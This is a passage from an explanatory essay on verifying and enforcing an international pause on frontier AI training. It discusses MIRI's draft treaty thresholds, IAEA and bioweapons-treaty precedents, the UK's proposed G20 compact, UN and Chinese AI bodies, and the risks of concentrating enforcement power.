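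Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. Several of these technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A pause that began in 2027 would probably have to rely at first on chip records, inspectors and intelligence agencies, which could catch a very large secret training run but not a modest one. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for help developing the missing tools.

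### A draft treaty with a very low limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries could join. People could keep using existing models.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and set a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Developers would have to declare smaller runs, down to 10^22, and let a new international agency monitor them. Owners of any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because such methods could make it possible to train a dangerous model below the limits.

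The limit is a thousandth of the computation used to train today's leading models and a hundredth of California's threshold. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach it, which is why MIRI can leave smaller groups of chips alone. But 290 of them would reach it in 100 days and cost about $1.4 million to rent. They would use no more power than a few hundred homes, so satellites would be little help in finding them.

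MIRI sets the limit so low because better training methods might, within a few years, let developers train a dangerous model without exceeding a higher limit. But the agency would then have to supervise universities and small companies as well as a handful of frontier developers. The restriction on research would be even harder to check, since a mathematician can improve an algorithm without any chips. A limit of 10^26 or 10^27 operations would be much easier to enforce for a pause of a year or two, but less safe for a pause of twenty years.

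The enforcement terms are the most controversial part. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, treaty members would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force, even if the country had never joined the treaty.

If superintelligence would kill everyone, a government might rationally accept some risk of war to prevent it. But threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is dangerous, and the threat may not be believable. Disputed evidence makes the problem worse, because a government that had to act before a secret training run finished would be relying on estimates like those for Horinger, where the upper figure is four times the lower.

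### Nuclear inspectors and the unpoliced ban on biological weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors check countries' records of nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. The agency has no army and cannot impose sanctions, but it can report a country to the Security Council.

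Inspectors have missed some nuclear weapons programmes and caught others. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site the IAEA was visiting. Inspectors missed it because they saw only the buildings Iraq had declared. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match what the government had told them. North Korea still left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

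The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of American companies. Opponents of AI inspections are likely to make the same arguments.

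A very large training run is like uranium enrichment in that it needs rare equipment from a few suppliers and a big building with plenty of power. Research on algorithms and small models is more like biology, because the equipment is ordinary and the same work can have good or bad uses. IAEA-style inspections would therefore suit a pause on the largest runs, but they would become less effective as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors also can't recover a model that already exists, since the parameters of a trillion-parameter model fit on a pocket-sized drive.

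The comparison with the IAEA is also weak because the agency's routine inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would have to concentrate on the United States and China. A better precedent for inspections between rival powers is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's countries destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. But it is easier to verify that a missile has been destroyed than that a chip is idle.

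The other weakness is how little time diplomats would have to respond to a violation. North Korea took more than three years to test a bomb after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that expelled AI inspectors and still had a million H100s connected together could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month. An agreement could lengthen this time by keeping chips in smaller groups at separate sites, or by storing some of them in the other country's custody, though this would make them less useful for ordinary work.

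### Proposals before governments

None of the main official proposals would pause anything. Britain's is the most recent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

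1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

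The guardrail on independent checks is the most useful for a later pause, because experts who already had access to developers in several countries could become its inspectors. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The guardrail on human control is the most ambitious. The Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took that guardrail literally might have to stop development until better methods existed, which Burnham has not proposed.

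Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Britain has a respected testing institute and no company that could win the AI race by itself, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The G20 has the right members for a deal, but it works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot make binding decisions.

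The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss how AI should be governed, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and neither body covers military AI.

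The panel could help decide what would justify ending a pause, a question inspectors cannot settle. An assessment by scientists from many countries would carry more weight in Beijing than one from Anthropic or an American agency, but less in Washington. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

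In July 2025, China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and offered to host it in Shanghai. Its main stated aims are cooperation and wider access to AI for developing countries. The proposal appeals to governments that fear a safety agreement would keep AI from them, but it would not limit the development of frontier models.

### Enforcement, legitimacy and concentrated power

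Inspectors can discover cheating but can't punish it. Between two equally strong countries, as between companies, the most credible penalty is that the other side resumes training. This threat might be enough to deter cheating if both governments fear a catastrophe more than they want to win, and if inspectors catch a violation before recursive self-improvement gives the violator a lasting lead.

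Force has been a poor substitute for inspections. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. Destroying a data centre might likewise delay one project and lead developers to hide the next one.

China has little reason to agree to a complete stop that would keep its developers several months behind. A cap at the present American level would be fairer to China but very hard to defend in Congress, because Chinese developers could use the pause to catch up. A compromise might combine this cap with inspections in both countries, so that American politicians could at least show they had gained something.

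An agreement between two countries would be easier to negotiate than a global one, and would cover most advanced AI development. According to Everlyn and colleagues, the United States and China have just over 70% of the world's data-centre capacity, and their companies develop nearly all the leading models. But about 190 other countries would have no say in a decision that affected them. Developing countries have a similar grievance about nuclear weapons, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs in return for a promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty also offered countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could address the grievance in a similar way, by offering other countries cheap access to existing models and votes on the inspectorate's board.

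It is harder to answer critics who fear that the institutions enforcing a global pause would lead to permanent tyranny. People would have a strong reason to seek control of a body that could decide who trained a powerful model, and a government that controlled it could exempt its own military. Supporters reply that a few companies and two governments already hold this power, with much less supervision. That is true, but a new central authority could still be abused.

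The risk depends largely on the body's powers. An agency that owned the only permitted frontier models, as some researchers have proposed, would be far more dangerous than one that counted chips and published its findings. Similarly, a device that only reports a chip's location is safer than one that can disable the chip remotely, which would let whoever held the codes shut down another country's hospitals and banks. Inspectors need to be able to find a forbidden training run, but governments could decide how to respond, as they do when the IAEA reports to the Security Council. The drawback is that any permanent member of the council, including the United States and China, can veto action.
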